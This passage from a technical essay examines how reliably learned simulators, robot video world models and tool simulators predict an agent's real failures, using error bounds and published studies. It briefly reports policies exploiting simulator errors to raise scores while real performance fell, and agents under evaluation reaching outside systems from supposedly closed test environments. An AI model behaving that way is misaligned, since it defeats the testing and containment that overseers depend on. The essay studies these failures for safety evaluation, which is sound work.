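With $e = 0.001$ and $T = 100$, the right-hand side is $1 - 0.999^{100}$, or about 9.5 percentage points. If the agent fails in 0.1% of simulated runs, its real failure rate could be anything from zero to 9.6%. A million more simulated runs would measure the 0.1% more precisely but wouldn't narrow that range. To show that the real rate is below 1%, the tester would need an $e$ of about 0.00009.

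An example adapted from Lobel and Parr shows that the bound can't be tightened without knowing more about the errors. In the model, the robot never slips. In reality, it has a 0.001 chance of slipping into lava at each step, so it fails in 9.5% of 100-step runs, while the model predicts no failures. Most models will do better than this, because many errors don't affect safety. If a model is wrong about which of two harmless tiles the robot lands on, the predicted failure rate may not change. But a tester can't rule out that the predicted failure rate is off by as much as the bound allows.

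A simpler version multiplies the one-step error by the number of steps, which gives 10 points here instead of 9.5. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) uses this version to analyse how well a simulator picks the best of several candidates, and adds a second term for errors in scoring the predicted outcomes. The pick is guaranteed to be right only if the best candidate's real score beats the others by more than twice the total error. Even with perfect scoring, a tester with a 10-point error could be sure of picking the safer of two policies only if their real failure rates differed by more than 20 points.

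### The simulation lemma

Reinforcement-learning researchers know this kind of result as the *simulation lemma*, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in 2002. It concerns a policy's *value*, the total reward it can expect, with a reward $t$ steps ahead multiplied by $\gamma^t$ for some discount factor $\gamma$ below 1. If each reward lies between 0 and 1 and the model gets the rewards right, the values in reality and in the model satisfy

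$$|V - \hat{V}| \le \frac{\gamma e}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The quantity $1/(1-\gamma)$ is roughly the number of steps that matter, so $\gamma = 0.99$ means about 100 steps. The error grows with the square of that number because a wrong prediction at one step can affect the rewards at all later steps. The failure bound grows more slowly because a run can fail only once.

For $\gamma = 0.99$, the value can't exceed 100. With $e = 0.001$, the lemma limits the error to 9.9. With $e = 0.02$, the limit is 198, which is useless. Lobel and Parr trace this to the usual proof, which lets the model misplace a fresh share of the probability at every step until it has misplaced more than all of it. Their version,

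$$|V - \hat{V}| \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-e)},$$

gives about 66 instead of 198 and never exceeds the largest possible value.

### Small distances that grow

Total variation distance is a poor measure of error for a model that predicts exact positions. If the robot ends up at one point and the model predicts another, the two distributions don't overlap, so the total variation distance is 1 whether the points are a millimetre or a kilometre apart.

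Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, measure how far apart the outcomes are instead. Let $\Delta$ be the largest error the model makes in one step, and let $K$ be the most by which a step can multiply the gap between two states. At each step, the existing error grows by a factor of at most $K$ and the model adds at most $\Delta$. After $n$ steps, the error is at most

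$$\Delta\,(1 + K + K^2 + \dots + K^{n-1}).$$

For a one-step error of 1 mm, this gives:

| Growth factor $K$ | After 10 steps | After 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.5 mm | 9.9 mm |
| 1.0 | 10 mm | 50 mm |
| 1.1 | 15.9 mm | 1,164 mm |

If the environment and the model have different growth factors, the bound holds with the smaller one. Asadi and colleagues prove that the error can reach the bound when the dynamics are linear and deterministic. For random dynamics, the same formula holds with the *Wasserstein distance*, the smallest average distance probability must move to turn one distribution into the other.

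The same paper also includes a counterpart to the simulation lemma, but it requires rewards that change gradually with the state. A penalty for crashing changes abruptly, because a millimetre can separate a near miss from a collision. A tester can instead compare the error bound with the predicted clearance. If the model predicts that a plan will stop the robot 15 cm from a wall, and $\Delta = 1$ mm and $K = 1.1$, the tester can rule out a collision for plans of up to 29 steps, but not for 30. This works for a fixed list of actions, such as an oracle planner's plan. An agent that reacts to what it observes may correct small errors, or overreact and enlarge them.

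Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022), in *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, trained neural networks on a simple simulated system whose stability they could adjust. When the system was stable, the prediction error soon levelled off. Near instability it grew quickly, and beyond that point it grew too fast to plot. The system's dynamics affected the error more than the kind of network did. This is a problem for safety testing because a robot that is tipping over or skidding is unstable just when the tester most needs an accurate prediction.

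### Why held-out error doesn't supply $e$

Engineers usually check a learned model on recordings kept out of its training data. This gives the model's average error over the states in those recordings, but the failure bound requires a limit on the error in every state the tested agent can reach.

Suppose 100 of a million held-out transitions cross a wet patch, and the model is completely wrong about those and perfect on the rest. Its average total variation error is only 0.0001, but if the tested agent crosses the patch in every run, the model can be wrong about every run. The average is also hard to measure, because total variation compares whole distributions, and a recording of continuous motion usually contains only one next state for each starting state.

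*A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a second simulation lemma that uses the average error on the recorded data, but adds a term for how far the tested policy departs from the policy that collected the data. Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, prove a similar bound. For rewards of at most 1, the real value can fall short of the predicted value by up to

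$$\frac{2\gamma(\epsilon_m + 2\epsilon_\pi)}{(1-\gamma)^2} + \frac{4\epsilon_\pi}{1-\gamma},$$

where $\epsilon_m$ is the average model error on the old policy's states and $\epsilon_\pi$ is the largest total variation distance between the two policies' choices of action. Take a model with no error at all on the old policy's states, and a new policy that chooses differently 1% of the time. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the bound is 400, when no policy can earn more than 100.

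Janner and colleagues regard their bound as too pessimistic, because it assumes the model generalises no better than the worst case. They trained a model on one policy's data, kept improving the policy and measured the model's error on each new version. The error rose as the policy changed, but more slowly when the model had more training data. This is encouraging, but measuring the error required running the new policies in the true environment, which a tester of a dangerous agent wants to avoid.

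Low error along the agent's own route is also weak evidence about whether another route exists. Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, point out that no single set of rollouts determines which states are reachable, because that depends on the whole environment. In their benchmark, people and language models explore a small grid world with no reward, then have to predict hidden parts of a scene, notice a change in the rules or plan a route to a target. A tester could check a learned dynamics model similarly by giving a planner tasks known to be possible or impossible and counting its wrong answers.

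### How a planner exploits the errors

All the bounds above compare reality and the model for one given policy or plan. An oracle planner tries many plans and keeps one that succeeds in the model, so it tends to pick plans for which the model is too optimistic, which researchers call *model exploitation*.

Suppose a task is impossible, but 1% of plans look successful in the model because of its errors. The chance that at least one of 300 independent candidates looks successful is

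$$1 - 0.99^{300} \approx 0.95.$$

A model that is correct on 99 plans in 100 would therefore make most impossible tasks look possible. In AIProbe's lava experiments, about 6,800 of 10,000 tasks were impossible. A planner with a 95% chance of finding a false success on each would report about 6,500 of them as solvable, and the agent's failure on each of those would count as an agent error.

The planner that You and colleagues tested tried 9,000 candidates at each planning stage. If those candidates were independent, keeping the chance of any false success below 5% would require that no more than about one failing plan in 175,000 look successful. Real candidates aren't independent, because planners of this kind generate new ones by varying the best of the last round. Similar candidates give errors fewer separate chances to occur, but once one candidate benefits from an error, the next round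 concentrates on plans like it.

*A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026) measured this effect in models that predict latent states. It compares the results to adversarial images, which are altered so that a neural network misclassifies them. With the standard planner, more rounds of planning increased the model's confidence of success but made the plan itself worse. In seven of the thirteen combinations of model, task and planner, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan from the same search had solved. This does not show up in most benchmarks because they let the robot replan during the run, as Gao and colleagues did.

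A planner can also misjudge how close it is to the goal. In a task where a point moves between two rooms, You and colleagues found places far from the goal whose latent states were misleadingly close to the goal's, and the planner got stuck there. An oracle planner with this flaw would report some possible tasks as impossible. More accurate predictions didn't help, and for goals 25 steps away, replacing the learned model with the exact simulator lowered the success rate from 92% to 84%. With a better measure of distance, exact predictions raised success by 7 to 24 percentage points on the two object-moving tasks, so wrong predictions had caused many of the remaining failures there.

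Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn in *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* that a learned simulator may be useful for ranking policies but unsafe for optimising them. An oracle planner is also an optimiser, so a tester may have good reason to trust a model's prediction of what an agent does, but much less reason to trust a plan found by searching in the same model.

### Four wrong verdicts on the lava grid

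In the 5×5 lava grid, one wrong tile can reverse a verdict. The agent below follows the earlier one-line policy, which sends it along the top row. The tester applies AIProbe's rule for attributing failures, but does so in a learned model.

| Wrong verdict | Openings in the real lava strip | The model's error | Result in the model | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden crash | Row 4 | Floor at (3, 1) | Agent is safe | Agent drives into lava |
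| Wrongly blamed agent | None | Floor at (3, 4) | Agent error | Environment error |
| False alarm | Rows 1 and 4 | Lava at (3, 1) | Agent error | Agent is safe |
| Wrongly excused agent | Row 4 | Lava at (3, 4) | Environment error | Agent error |

The mistake that caused the miscoded tile in the training simulator also hides the crash, so the tester approves an agent that will be destroyed on its second real move.

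In the test where the agent is wrongly blamed, the model omits the lava in row 4 of a solid strip. The agent fails in the top row, but the planner "solves" the impossible task by going through a gap that exists only in the model. The developer may then retrain the policy unnecessarily. If the retraining uses the same model, the agent could learn to drive into the lava at (3, 4).

The false alarm comes from lava that the model wrongly places in the top row. The agent's route is safe in the real environment but fails in the model, while the planner finds a way through the other opening. The developer may spend time fixing a policy that already works, or discard it.

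A learned model can hide an agent's fault just by showing the opening in row 4 as closed when it is really open. The planner then finds no route, and the tester blames the layout, even though the task was possible and the agent would have failed it. If the tester sets such tasks aside, nobody fixes the policy.

Search makes a missed hazard more damaging than an invented one. Suppose the model gets each of the five tiles in the strip wrong with probability 2%, independently of the others. A solid strip appears to have an opening if the model misses even one lava tile, which happens with probability $1 - 0.98^5$, or about 9.6%. A strip with one opening appears closed only if the model gets the opening wrong and all four lava tiles right, with probability $0.02 \times 0.98^4$, or about 1.8%. When there are more routes to the goal, it takes more invented obstacles to close them all.

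A learned model is most likely to miss hazards that its recordings leave out. Testers can also miss a collision. In a model like that of Gao and colleagues, the robot may appear to stop at an obstacle, so a tester who checks only the predicted position would not see that it crashed.

### What the defences cost

*Ensemble disagreement* can expose a plan that passes only because one network is wrong. If each of five networks wrongly approved 1% of failing plans, and their mistakes were independent, all five would approve the same failing plan only once in ten billion. But networks trained on the same recordings make some of the same mistakes. If all five wrongly approved just 0.2% of failing plans, a search over 300 independent failing plans would find at least one of these about 45% of the time. An ensemble of five also takes about five times as much computing to train and query as a single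 network.

Janner and colleagues pick a network from an ensemble at random for each step of a rollout, which makes it harder for a policy to rely on any one network's errors. Gao and colleagues mention an earlier method for tree planners that drops branches on which an ensemble of value estimates disagrees.

With *penalties for uncertainty*, the planner maximises predicted success minus a penalty for states where the model lacks data, much as ReQueST favours likely trajectories. But the penalty can rule out a real route that nobody recorded. The planner would then find no plan, and the tester could excuse a faulty agent. The penalty also doesn't correct the agent's own rollout, because the agent's policy chooses those actions.

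The benefit can also be small. In one comparison, You and colleagues used a planning objective that penalised predicted final states more the further they were from the training data. Compared with straight-line distance, it raised the success rate in four of twelve settings, by 1 to 14 points, and lowered it in the other eight, by up to 5. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* identifies another weakness in scores that measure how unfamiliar a predicted trajectory looks. The planner has already optimised that trajectory to look as if it reaches the goal, so a false plan can look as ordinary as a real one. The paper proposes checking each plan against its own prediction instead, which doesn't require retraining the model.

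Short rollouts leave errors less time to grow. With $e = 0.001$, the failure bound is about 1 point over 10 steps and 9.5 points over 100 steps. Janner and colleagues start their rollouts from recorded real states and continue each for a few steps in the learned model. On a simulated one-legged hopping robot, whose full task lasts 1,000 steps, training worked best when they gradually increased rollout length from 1 step to 15. Their model was accurate enough for 200-step rollouts, but these gave worse results. Rollouts of 500 steps were too inaccurate for effective training.

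They found little sign that the policy exploited the model's errors. The trained policy's predicted and real rewards on the hopping task were closely correlated, and across all their tasks the model tended to underestimate the real reward. They suggest that short rollouts gave the policy fewer opportunities to exploit errors. But they were training policies, and a safety test often can't use short rollouts because it has to follow a run to its end.

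A tester can use a short rollout to examine what an agent would do in the ten steps after a recorded near miss, but not whether the agent would get into that situation or whether a hundred-step route to the goal exists. A short rollout may also miss dangers that build up slowly, such as a battery running down. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, describes a method that sets the length of each rollout according to the model's uncertainty. It also describes models that predict a whole stretch of the trajectory at once instead of feeding each prediction into the next.

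When a rollout leaves the region covered by the data, the most cautious response is to withhold a verdict. The tester might do this whenever the ensemble's predictions differ by more than a set amount, or when the predicted clearance is smaller than the possible error. Another option, which Gao and colleagues mention but don't use, is to train a separate classifier to recognise where the model is reliable. The classifier needs examples of the model's correct and incorrect predictions, so it has the same difficulty with unrecorded dangers.

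Withholding verdicts may leave the most important cases undecided. Suppose a tester simulates 1,000 runs, gets 9 failures and 891 successes, and withholds a verdict on the other 100. The simulated failure rate is then between 0.9% and 10.9%, before allowing for errors in the 900 verdicts. Reporting 9 failures out of 900, or 1%, would assume that the withheld runs fail no more often than the rest. They may well fail more often, since people tend to avoid dangerous situations when making recordings.

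*Replaying the plan in reality* can show that a task is possible. If the robot carries out the planner's actions and reaches the goal safely, a safe plan exists, even if the model was poor. The robot can also replan along the way, because any safe route is enough. A failed replay doesn't show that the task is impossible, since a different plan might have worked.

Replaying a plan sends a robot along a route checked only in a flawed model, and testers may be unable to recreate the original starting conditions. Replay also catches only some wrong verdicts. It would clear the wrongly blamed agent, because the route through the imaginary gap would fail. It can't correct a verdict that wrongly excused an agent, because the planner found no plan to replay. The hidden crash would also go unnoticed, since the agent passed and the planner's route may be safe. To find that crash, the tester has to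 run the agent itself, perhaps on a copy of the grid with red tape in place of the lava.

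## How well do learned video models predict what robots do?

Many robot policies choose their actions from camera images, so a learned model that simulates the robot's surroundings has to produce images too. A *video world model* is a learned dynamics model that predicts video frames. Engineers usually take a model that already generates ordinary video and train it further on recordings of robots and the actions they took. Several groups have tested robot policies inside such models and compared the results with real trials.

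### Testing a policy on generated video

In *closed-loop evaluation*, the policy and the video model take turns:

1. The tester supplies a first frame, usually a photograph of a real scene, and an instruction such as "put the carrot in the bowl".
2. The policy receives the frame and chooses its next actions.
3. The video model receives those actions and the recent frames, and generates the frames that should follow.
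4. The policy receives the generated frames and chooses again.
5. When time runs out, a person or a program watches the video and decides whether the robot succeeded.

The tester can repeat this from many first frames to predict the policy's success rate, then compare the prediction with the rate on a real robot.

The test works only if the generated frames depend on the policy's actions. A model that ignored the actions could produce realistic-looking footage and still give good and bad policies the same score. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang et al., 2026) compared ways of passing actions to the same small video model and scored how closely the generated arm followed the real arm's path. Without actions, the score was 0.158. Cross-attention, in which the network uses a separate list of actions as it generates each frame, raised it only to 0.162. The highest score, 0.353, came from drawing the commanded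 movements as images, lining them up with the video and feeding both into the network together.

Researchers also use a simpler check called *replayed evaluation*. They record a real run, give its actions to the video model and compare the generated video with the recording. The policy does not run during the replay, so it never reacts to the model's mistakes.

Suppose a gripper closes just beside a carrot. On the real robot, the policy receives an image of an empty gripper and tries again. In a closed-loop test, if the video model wrongly shows the carrot in the gripper, the policy responds by moving the carrot to the bowl, and the judge records a success. In a replay of recorded actions, the second attempt happens whatever the model showed for the first, so the generated run may come to match the real one again. Recorded actions can also reveal whether a grasp succeeded, because an arm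 that rises and moves toward the bowl has probably picked something up. A model can learn that pattern without being good at predicting grasps.

The video model HF-WM produced scores that correlate at 0.98 with real results across six policies. It received recorded action sequences, so this figure isn't comparable with those from closed-loop tests. Replaying recorded actions also can't replace real trials, because someone has to run the tested policy on a robot to get the actions, and by then its result is known.

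### Eight Gemini policies in Veo

*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* evaluates robot policies in closed loop, covering ordinary performance, unfamiliar scenes and safety. The team started from Veo 2, Google's text-to-video model, and trained it further on a large set of robot recordings. The new model takes the current image and a sequence of future robot poses, and generates the matching frames. The robot has four cameras, one overhead, one at the side and one on each wrist. The model generates all four views as tiles of a single picture, because one camera often can't show where everything is.

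The researchers tested eight variants of the Gemini Robotics On-Device policy on five tasks, such as putting grapes into one compartment of a box. They varied the objects' positions, the clutter on the table and the backdrop. They also paraphrased the instructions, translated them into Spanish, changed how detailed they were, and added misspellings, such as "put the brwn bar into the top pckt of the lnch bag". This gave 80 pairs of scene and instruction. Each generated run started from a real frame and lasted eight seconds, and people judged whether it succeeded.

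The team reports that the model ranked the eight variants accurately and that predicted and real success rates had a strong linear relationship. The predicted rates were lower than the real ones. The scenes closely resembled those in the training recordings of both the policies and the video model, so this part of the study tests the model under familiar conditions. The real success rates are also imprecise. If each variant had one real trial per pair, a success rate of 50% would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way, too wide to separate variants that perform almost equally well.

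The second part of the Veo study is more unusual. The researchers wanted to test policies in scenes that nobody had set up, so they took an overhead photograph and had an image-editing model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, change it according to a written description. A separate version of Veo 2 then generated the other three camera views to match. They made four kinds of change:

- a red, green or blue cloth on the table;
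- a small unfamiliar soft toy, 3 to 4 inches long, as a distraction;
- a large one, 10 to 12 inches long;
- an unfamiliar object for the robot to handle, such as a toy jeep or a pink kitchen brush, with the instruction changed to match.

To check the predictions, the researchers rebuilt the edited scenes as closely as they could with real cloths, toys and other objects. They ran more than 1,600 real trials across the edited and ordinary scenes.

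For the policy that did best in ordinary scenes, the model predicted that the soft toys would reduce performance the least, a new background more, and a new object the most. Results from real trials largely followed this pattern, with a Pearson correlation of 0.86 and an MMRV (SIMPLER's measure of wrongly ordered results) of 0.06. The predicted success rates were again too low.

The videos also showed why many of the failures with new objects happened. When told to put the pink brush in the bowl, the policy reached for a banana. A developer could not learn this from the success rate alone. They can respond by, for example, collecting more demonstrations with unusual objects.

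The team then compared five versions of the policy under each kind of change. Predicted and real rates were strongly correlated, especially for backgrounds and distractors. Every version did badly with new objects, which left little difference between them to predict.

### Searching edited scenes for danger

Adding a hazard to a photograph with an image editor is as easy as adding a soft toy. For its safety search, the Gemini Robotics Team generated pairs of tabletop scenes and requests, and filtered them with a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The team kept a pair only if the scene contained something potentially unsafe, such as a sharp knife or a full glass, if working out the safe action required both the image and the request, and if the pair contained an ambiguity. For example, the request might not specify which bottle to pick up, one possible place to put an object might be too close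 to a person, or an object might need a particular grip.

The researchers then ran the policy in the video model, starting from these scenes. The unsafe runs included the two described earlier, the one with the hand near the red block and the one with the scissors on the laptop. When the researchers rebuilt both scenes with real props, the robot behaved in the same unsafe way.

This is real evidence that the method can find dangerous behaviour before anyone gets hurt. It doesn't show how often the method is right, for which a tester would need two error rates:

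| | Robot unsafe in reality | Robot safe in reality |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe in the video model | Found hazard | False alarm |
| Safe in the video model | Missed hazard | Correctly passed |

Both rebuilt scenes belong in the top left cell. To estimate the share of false alarms, the team would have to rebuild a random sample of the scenes in which the model predicted danger. Even if these two scenes had been such a sample and both were confirmed, as few as 22% of the alarms could be real, at the usual 95% confidence level. The true uncertainty is larger because researchers tend to pick clear cases to rebuild.

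Missed hazards are the more serious gap, and the two examples don't cover them. Measuring them requires rebuilding scenes that the model predicted were safe. Sixty such trials without an unsafe action would show, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 5% of those scenes are dangerous. Sixty trials is a modest number, but each needs a stand-in for a hand, a blade or a hot surface, and the robot may do something no one predicted.

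The rehearsals with cloths and toys show that the model can handle edited scenes in general, but they don't fill this gap, because a soft toy at the edge of the table mostly needs to stay where it is. With a full glass, the model has to correctly predict the spill when the gripper knocks it.

The team lists several limits of its system that bear on safety. Veo still has trouble with contact, particularly with small objects. In one generated run, an object appeared from nothing while the gripper was handling a different one. Such an error could put an obstacle in the robot's path or supply an object that the robot had failed to pick up. Runs last eight seconds, which is too short for many kinds of harm to appear, so a robot that left a piece of plastic on a hot stove would pass. Runs of a minute or more with four consistent camera views remain a goal. People also have to watch and score every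 video, so a search over many thousands of scenes would need a large staff or an automatic judge.

### Training on failures as well as successes

Video models can mispredict how objects behave when a robot touches them, which *PlayWorld* (Yin, Mei and colleagues, 2026) attributes to the training data. Most video models for robots learn from demonstrations in which a skilled operator completes the task, so they see few missed grasps, slips or collisions. When a policy fumbles, a model trained this way tends to show it succeeding, because success is what usually followed in the recordings. *PlayWorld* calls this *hallucinated success* and reports that it was the most common error in the study's models trained on human recordings.

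They addressed this by letting a robot play with objects on a table. A vision-language model proposed tasks based on what was on the table, such as stacking one block on another, and an existing policy attempted them. The wording of the tasks was deliberately varied, because unfamiliar verbs and descriptions made the policy behave less predictably, which produced more varied contact. The system ran unsupervised for up to eight hours at a time, including overnight, and collected 30 hours of recordings with three sets of objects: a bowl with a carrot and a toy bear, two blocks, and a towel.

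The researchers first compared models by replay, using more than 500 clips of real runs sorted into successes and five kinds of problems, such as slips and missed grasps. They measured error by how different the generated and real frames looked to a neural network. With six hours of training data each, the model trained on robot play had only 2% lower error on successes than the model trained on demonstrations, but 8% to 18% lower error on the other five categories. A tester who checked only successful runs would have missed most of the difference.

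Yin and colleagues then ran a closed-loop test with 18 policies. They trained some from scratch and adapted others from π0, a general-purpose robot policy, using demonstrations of varying number and quality. Each policy made 20 attempts on the real robot and 50 in the video model. The correlation between real and predicted success rates was 0.88. The model trained on play also predicted roughly how the policies failed, which matters for safety testing because a missed grasp and a collision have different consequences.

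The policies ranged from poor to good, which makes a high correlation easier to reach, and the tests used the same kinds of objects as the training recordings. With twenty real attempts, the measured success rate of a policy that succeeds half the time has a margin of error of about 22 percentage points either way. Still, this correlation is based on more policies than any other closed-loop correlation described here, and those policies differ from the one that generated the training data.

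More varied training data didn't always help. A model trained on recordings of people playing freely with the objects by remote control did worst, and often produced blurry frames. The researchers suggest that this was because people's play didn't resemble what policies do. A tester's training recordings should therefore include the kinds of mistakes the tested agent is likely to make, which is hard to arrange if nobody yet knows what those are.

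The robot played unattended, so it also had a safety filter that limited how its joints moved and kept it inside a conservative workspace. As a result, the 30 hours of failures are mostly harmless ones, such as a dropped carrot, and a model trained on them has had little chance to learn what a violent collision looks like.

PlayWorld also reports a problem with testing a policy in the model that trained it. Yin and colleagues improved weak policies with reinforcement learning inside their video model, raising real-world success rates by up to 65%. But when training went on too long, some policies learned to exploit small errors in the model, so their scores in the model rose while their real-world performance fell. The researchers recommend checking progress on the real robot and stopping early.

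### Keeping the video stable

Errors accumulate in generated video as they do in any rollout, partly because the model trains on real frames but has to continue from its own slightly wrong ones during a test. *Persistent Robot World Models* (Bardhan, Drozdik and colleagues, 2026) shows a generated bowl dissolving into a blob within seconds.

The researchers trained an existing model, Ctrl-World, on its own output, because real recordings contain no generated frames and more of them would not solve this problem. At each training step, the model generates up to nine short clips in a row, so that its recent history contains its own errors. It then generates 16 alternative continuations. A program compares each one with the real recording, and training makes the better continuations more likely and the worse ones less likely.

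In runs of about 11 seconds, the new version, PersistWorld, beat the original on roughly 98% of recordings, and people comparing videos side by side preferred it 174 times to 43. Its agreement with real policy results improved much less, from a correlation of 0.796 to 0.822 over three policies and three tasks. MMRV fell more clearly, from 0.053 to 0.006, so the new version made fewer or smaller ranking errors. With so few policies, it is hard to tell whether the clearer pictures made the test better. The training rewards frames that look like the recording, and a small error in whether the robot's fingers have closed on an object may barely affect that score.

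In *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation*, Wang, Syed and colleagues (2026) used a simpler defence. They added a little noise to the recent frames during training, much as Lutter and colleagues did with recorded states. Their model generates 15 frames per second on one consumer graphics card, and they report stable interaction for more than ten minutes, whereas each Veo test lasted eight seconds. The trade-off is a narrower model. Its images are 128 pixels square, each task has its own model trained on about 600 recorded episodes, and the researchers restricted the robot's movements in some tasks.

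Researchers tested four types of policy at different stages of training on four tasks: pushing a T-shaped block into place, threading a rope through clips, putting a mug on a plate and sweeping a pile into a tray. For each task, they ran every policy from the same 20 starting arrangements in a learned video model and on the real robot, which removed one source of noise from the comparison. Simulated and real scores were strongly correlated on all four tasks.

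However, the 20 arrangements came from the model's own training distribution, so the results show how well the model predicts new policies in familiar situations. They don't show how well it predicts any policy in an unfamiliar situation, which is usually what a safety tester wants to know.

### Who judges the video?

Even a perfect prediction of what a robot does won't help if the judge scores it wrongly. Wang and colleagues scored block-pushing by the block's best overlap with the target at any moment of the run, so a robot that lined up the block and then swept it off the table would get a full score.

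Ma and colleagues looked into automatic judging on a large scale. They collected generated runs from more than 100 teams that had entered a 2026 competition, with starting scenes kept out of the training data. Their headline count of 324,000 rollouts refers to short segments. A complete run takes 20 to 30 of them, so there were between about 11,000 and 16,000 complete runs. People scored each run from 0 to 3 by comparing it with a real one:

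| Score | Outcome matches the real run | Quality of the video |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Yes | High |
| 2 | Yes | Low |
| 1 | No | High |
| 0 | No | Low |

The researchers then compared these human scores with automatic measures of video quality. The best predictor was whether objects kept their appearance from frame to frame, with a correlation of 0.88. Measures of stability in the background and in fine texture correlated negatively with the scores, at −0.45 and −0.42. A video in which nothing moves does very well on both measures, even though it shows none of the policy's actions. These correlations are not comparable to the PlayWorld figure, which compares predicted and real success rates for a set of policies.

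Such misleading measures can still distort a comparison when they are averaged with others. When Ma and colleagues added general videos of physical events to the training data, the average of seven automatic measures rose from 0.565 to 0.614, and they concluded that this mixture was the best. But without the texture measure, the average of the other six published scores falls slightly, from 0.619 to 0.612. The general videos may still help, but the seven-measure average is weak evidence that they do.

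To replace human scorers, the researchers trained a vision-language model on people's scores. On more than 5,000 videos, it gave exactly the same score as people 87.8% of the time and was within one point 99.2% of the time. The second figure overstates the model's reliability, because a score of 2 means that the generated run had the right outcome and a score of 1 means that it had the wrong one. A one-point error can therefore mean that the model misjudged the outcome, which is all the tester needs to know. The 0-to-3 scale also requires a real run for comparison, so testers can use it to decide which video model to trust, but not to score a new policy that has never run on a real robot.

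Judging physical contact is harder still. Ma and colleagues had another vision-language model rate whether contact and forces looked realistic, and its ratings correlated at −0.11 with the human scores. Yin and colleagues used vision-language models to provide rewards for training, and the models' mistakes often made training unstable. A safety tester needs this kind of judgement to tell whether a gripper brushed a hand or stopped just short, so for now people should check at least a sample of the videos.

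### How many results lie behind a correlation?

A correlation based on a few policies can be high by luck. If the points are independent, a standard formula gives these rough 95% intervals for the true correlation:

| Model | Points compared | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlayWorld | 18 policies | 0.88 | 0.69 to 0.95 |
| PersistWorld | 3 policies on each of 3 tasks | 0.82 | 0.35 to 0.96 |
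| Veo, edited scenes | 1 policy under 4 kinds of change | 0.86 | −0.58 to 1.00 |
| HF-WM, replayed actions | 6 policies | 0.98 | 0.82 to 1.00 |

The interval for PersistWorld easily includes 0.796, the result for the model it was meant to improve on. The four points from Veo are too few to establish much, although their order was sensible and the study's comparison of eight policies adds support. The points are also rarely independent. Two versions of one policy, saved at different stages of training, tend to fail in the same ways, so the true intervals are probably wider.

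The groups that built the four closed-loop models also ran the tests, mostly on their own robots and with policies they had trained themselves. Results can differ with other policies. In October 2026, researchers reported that some video models reversed the real ranking of Octo and OpenVLA, two publicly available robot policies, so a developer using one of those models to choose between them would have picked the worse policy. SIMPLER's results showed that a good correlation across many policies doesn't rule out such reversals.

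### Too easy or too hard

The direction of the error also varies between models. Veo's predicted success rates were too low in both ordinary and edited scenes. The Interactive World Simulator's scores were slightly too high on three of the four tasks, all except block-pushing. Models trained only on successful demonstrations can greatly overestimate success rates because they hallucinate successes where the real robot would fail.

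Training data probably explains part of why some video models overestimate a robot's success and others underestimate it. A model trained mostly on successful attempts predicts that a doubtful grasp will succeed, while one that loses track of small objects during contact is more likely to predict that a good grasp will fail. Testers therefore can't assume which way a model will err, or reuse a correction for a different model or even a different task.

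A video model that makes tasks too hard can hide dangerous behavior, because much of the harm a robot can do requires competence. Pessimistic errors therefore don't provide the margin of safety that they do in calculations for a bridge or a brake. The robot has to succeed in closing the laptop on the scissors to break it, and it has to pick up the knife before it can cut someone. If Veo wrongly shows the knife slipping from the gripper, the dangerous part of the run never happens, and the policy passes.

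Models that make tasks too easy miss the opposite kind of accident, such as when the robot drops a glass in reality but keeps hold of it in the video. A tester who cares about both kinds has to measure the error separately for each, which none of these studies did. They checked predicted success against hundreds of real trials, but the evidence on predicted harm consists of a few rebuilt scenes.

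## What stands in for a simulator when the agent is a language model?

A language-model agent acts by writing text, either as messages to people or as *tool calls*, which are requests to a program to send an email, edit a file or query a database. Its environment consists of files, web services, accounts and people, all of which hold state. For example, whether it is safe to delete a folder may depend on whether last week's backup worked.

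Developers can't reproduce all of this for training. *CM2* (2026), a paper on training tool-using agents, attributes this to the engineering work of maintaining real services, and describes simulation by language models as the dominant way to avoid that work. So these agents may well have trained in a simulator, as Mehta and colleagues assume, but that simulator may be another language model that makes up the services' replies.

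Testers have three substitutes for the real environment and often combine them. A *sandbox* runs real software isolated from the outside world. A *simulated user* is a language model that plays the person, and a *tool simulator* is a language model that writes the outputs the agent's tools would have returned.

### Sandboxes with real software

If an agent deletes a file in a sandbox, later commands that need the file will fail. Real software produces these consequences, so nobody has to predict them.

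*An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint test by the AI safety institutes of Singapore and Korea. They checked three agents for leaks of sensitive data during 12 routine tasks, such as onboarding an employee or handling a refund. Most tools ran on local servers filled with invented company records, including a private copy of GitLab, a service for storing code. This let the institutes set timestamps to fit each scenario, which a live service would not have allowed. But they found Slack, a messaging service, too difficult to reproduce, so they connected the agents to a real workspace where actual users could see what the agents posted.

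An agent can also get out of a test environment through any connection to the outside. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each reported that agents under evaluation had reached other organisations' real systems from environments that were supposed to be closed.

*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) orders test environments by realism, from recorded logs through simulated tools and sandboxes to live systems. It finds that more realistic benchmarks consistently report more unsafe behaviour than less realistic ones that test similar risks. The benchmarks may also differ in their tasks and scoring, so realism may not fully explain the gap. Still, testers shouldn't assume that an unrealistic test will overstate the risk.

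### One call to a simulated tool

Suppose a user asks an agent to free up space on a team's shared drive by deleting old backups. The agent first calls a tool to list the files in the backup folder. There is no real drive, so the testing program passes the call to a tool simulator. In *PhGPO* (2026), the simulator's prompt contains the task, the user's request, the most recent tool calls, a description of the tool and the arguments the agent supplied.

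The simulator replies with invented names, sizes and dates for three files. Some developers ask the simulator to make such details convincing. *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (2026), for example, prompts the simulator to write "ProjectReport 2024 Q1.pdf" instead of "file1.txt".

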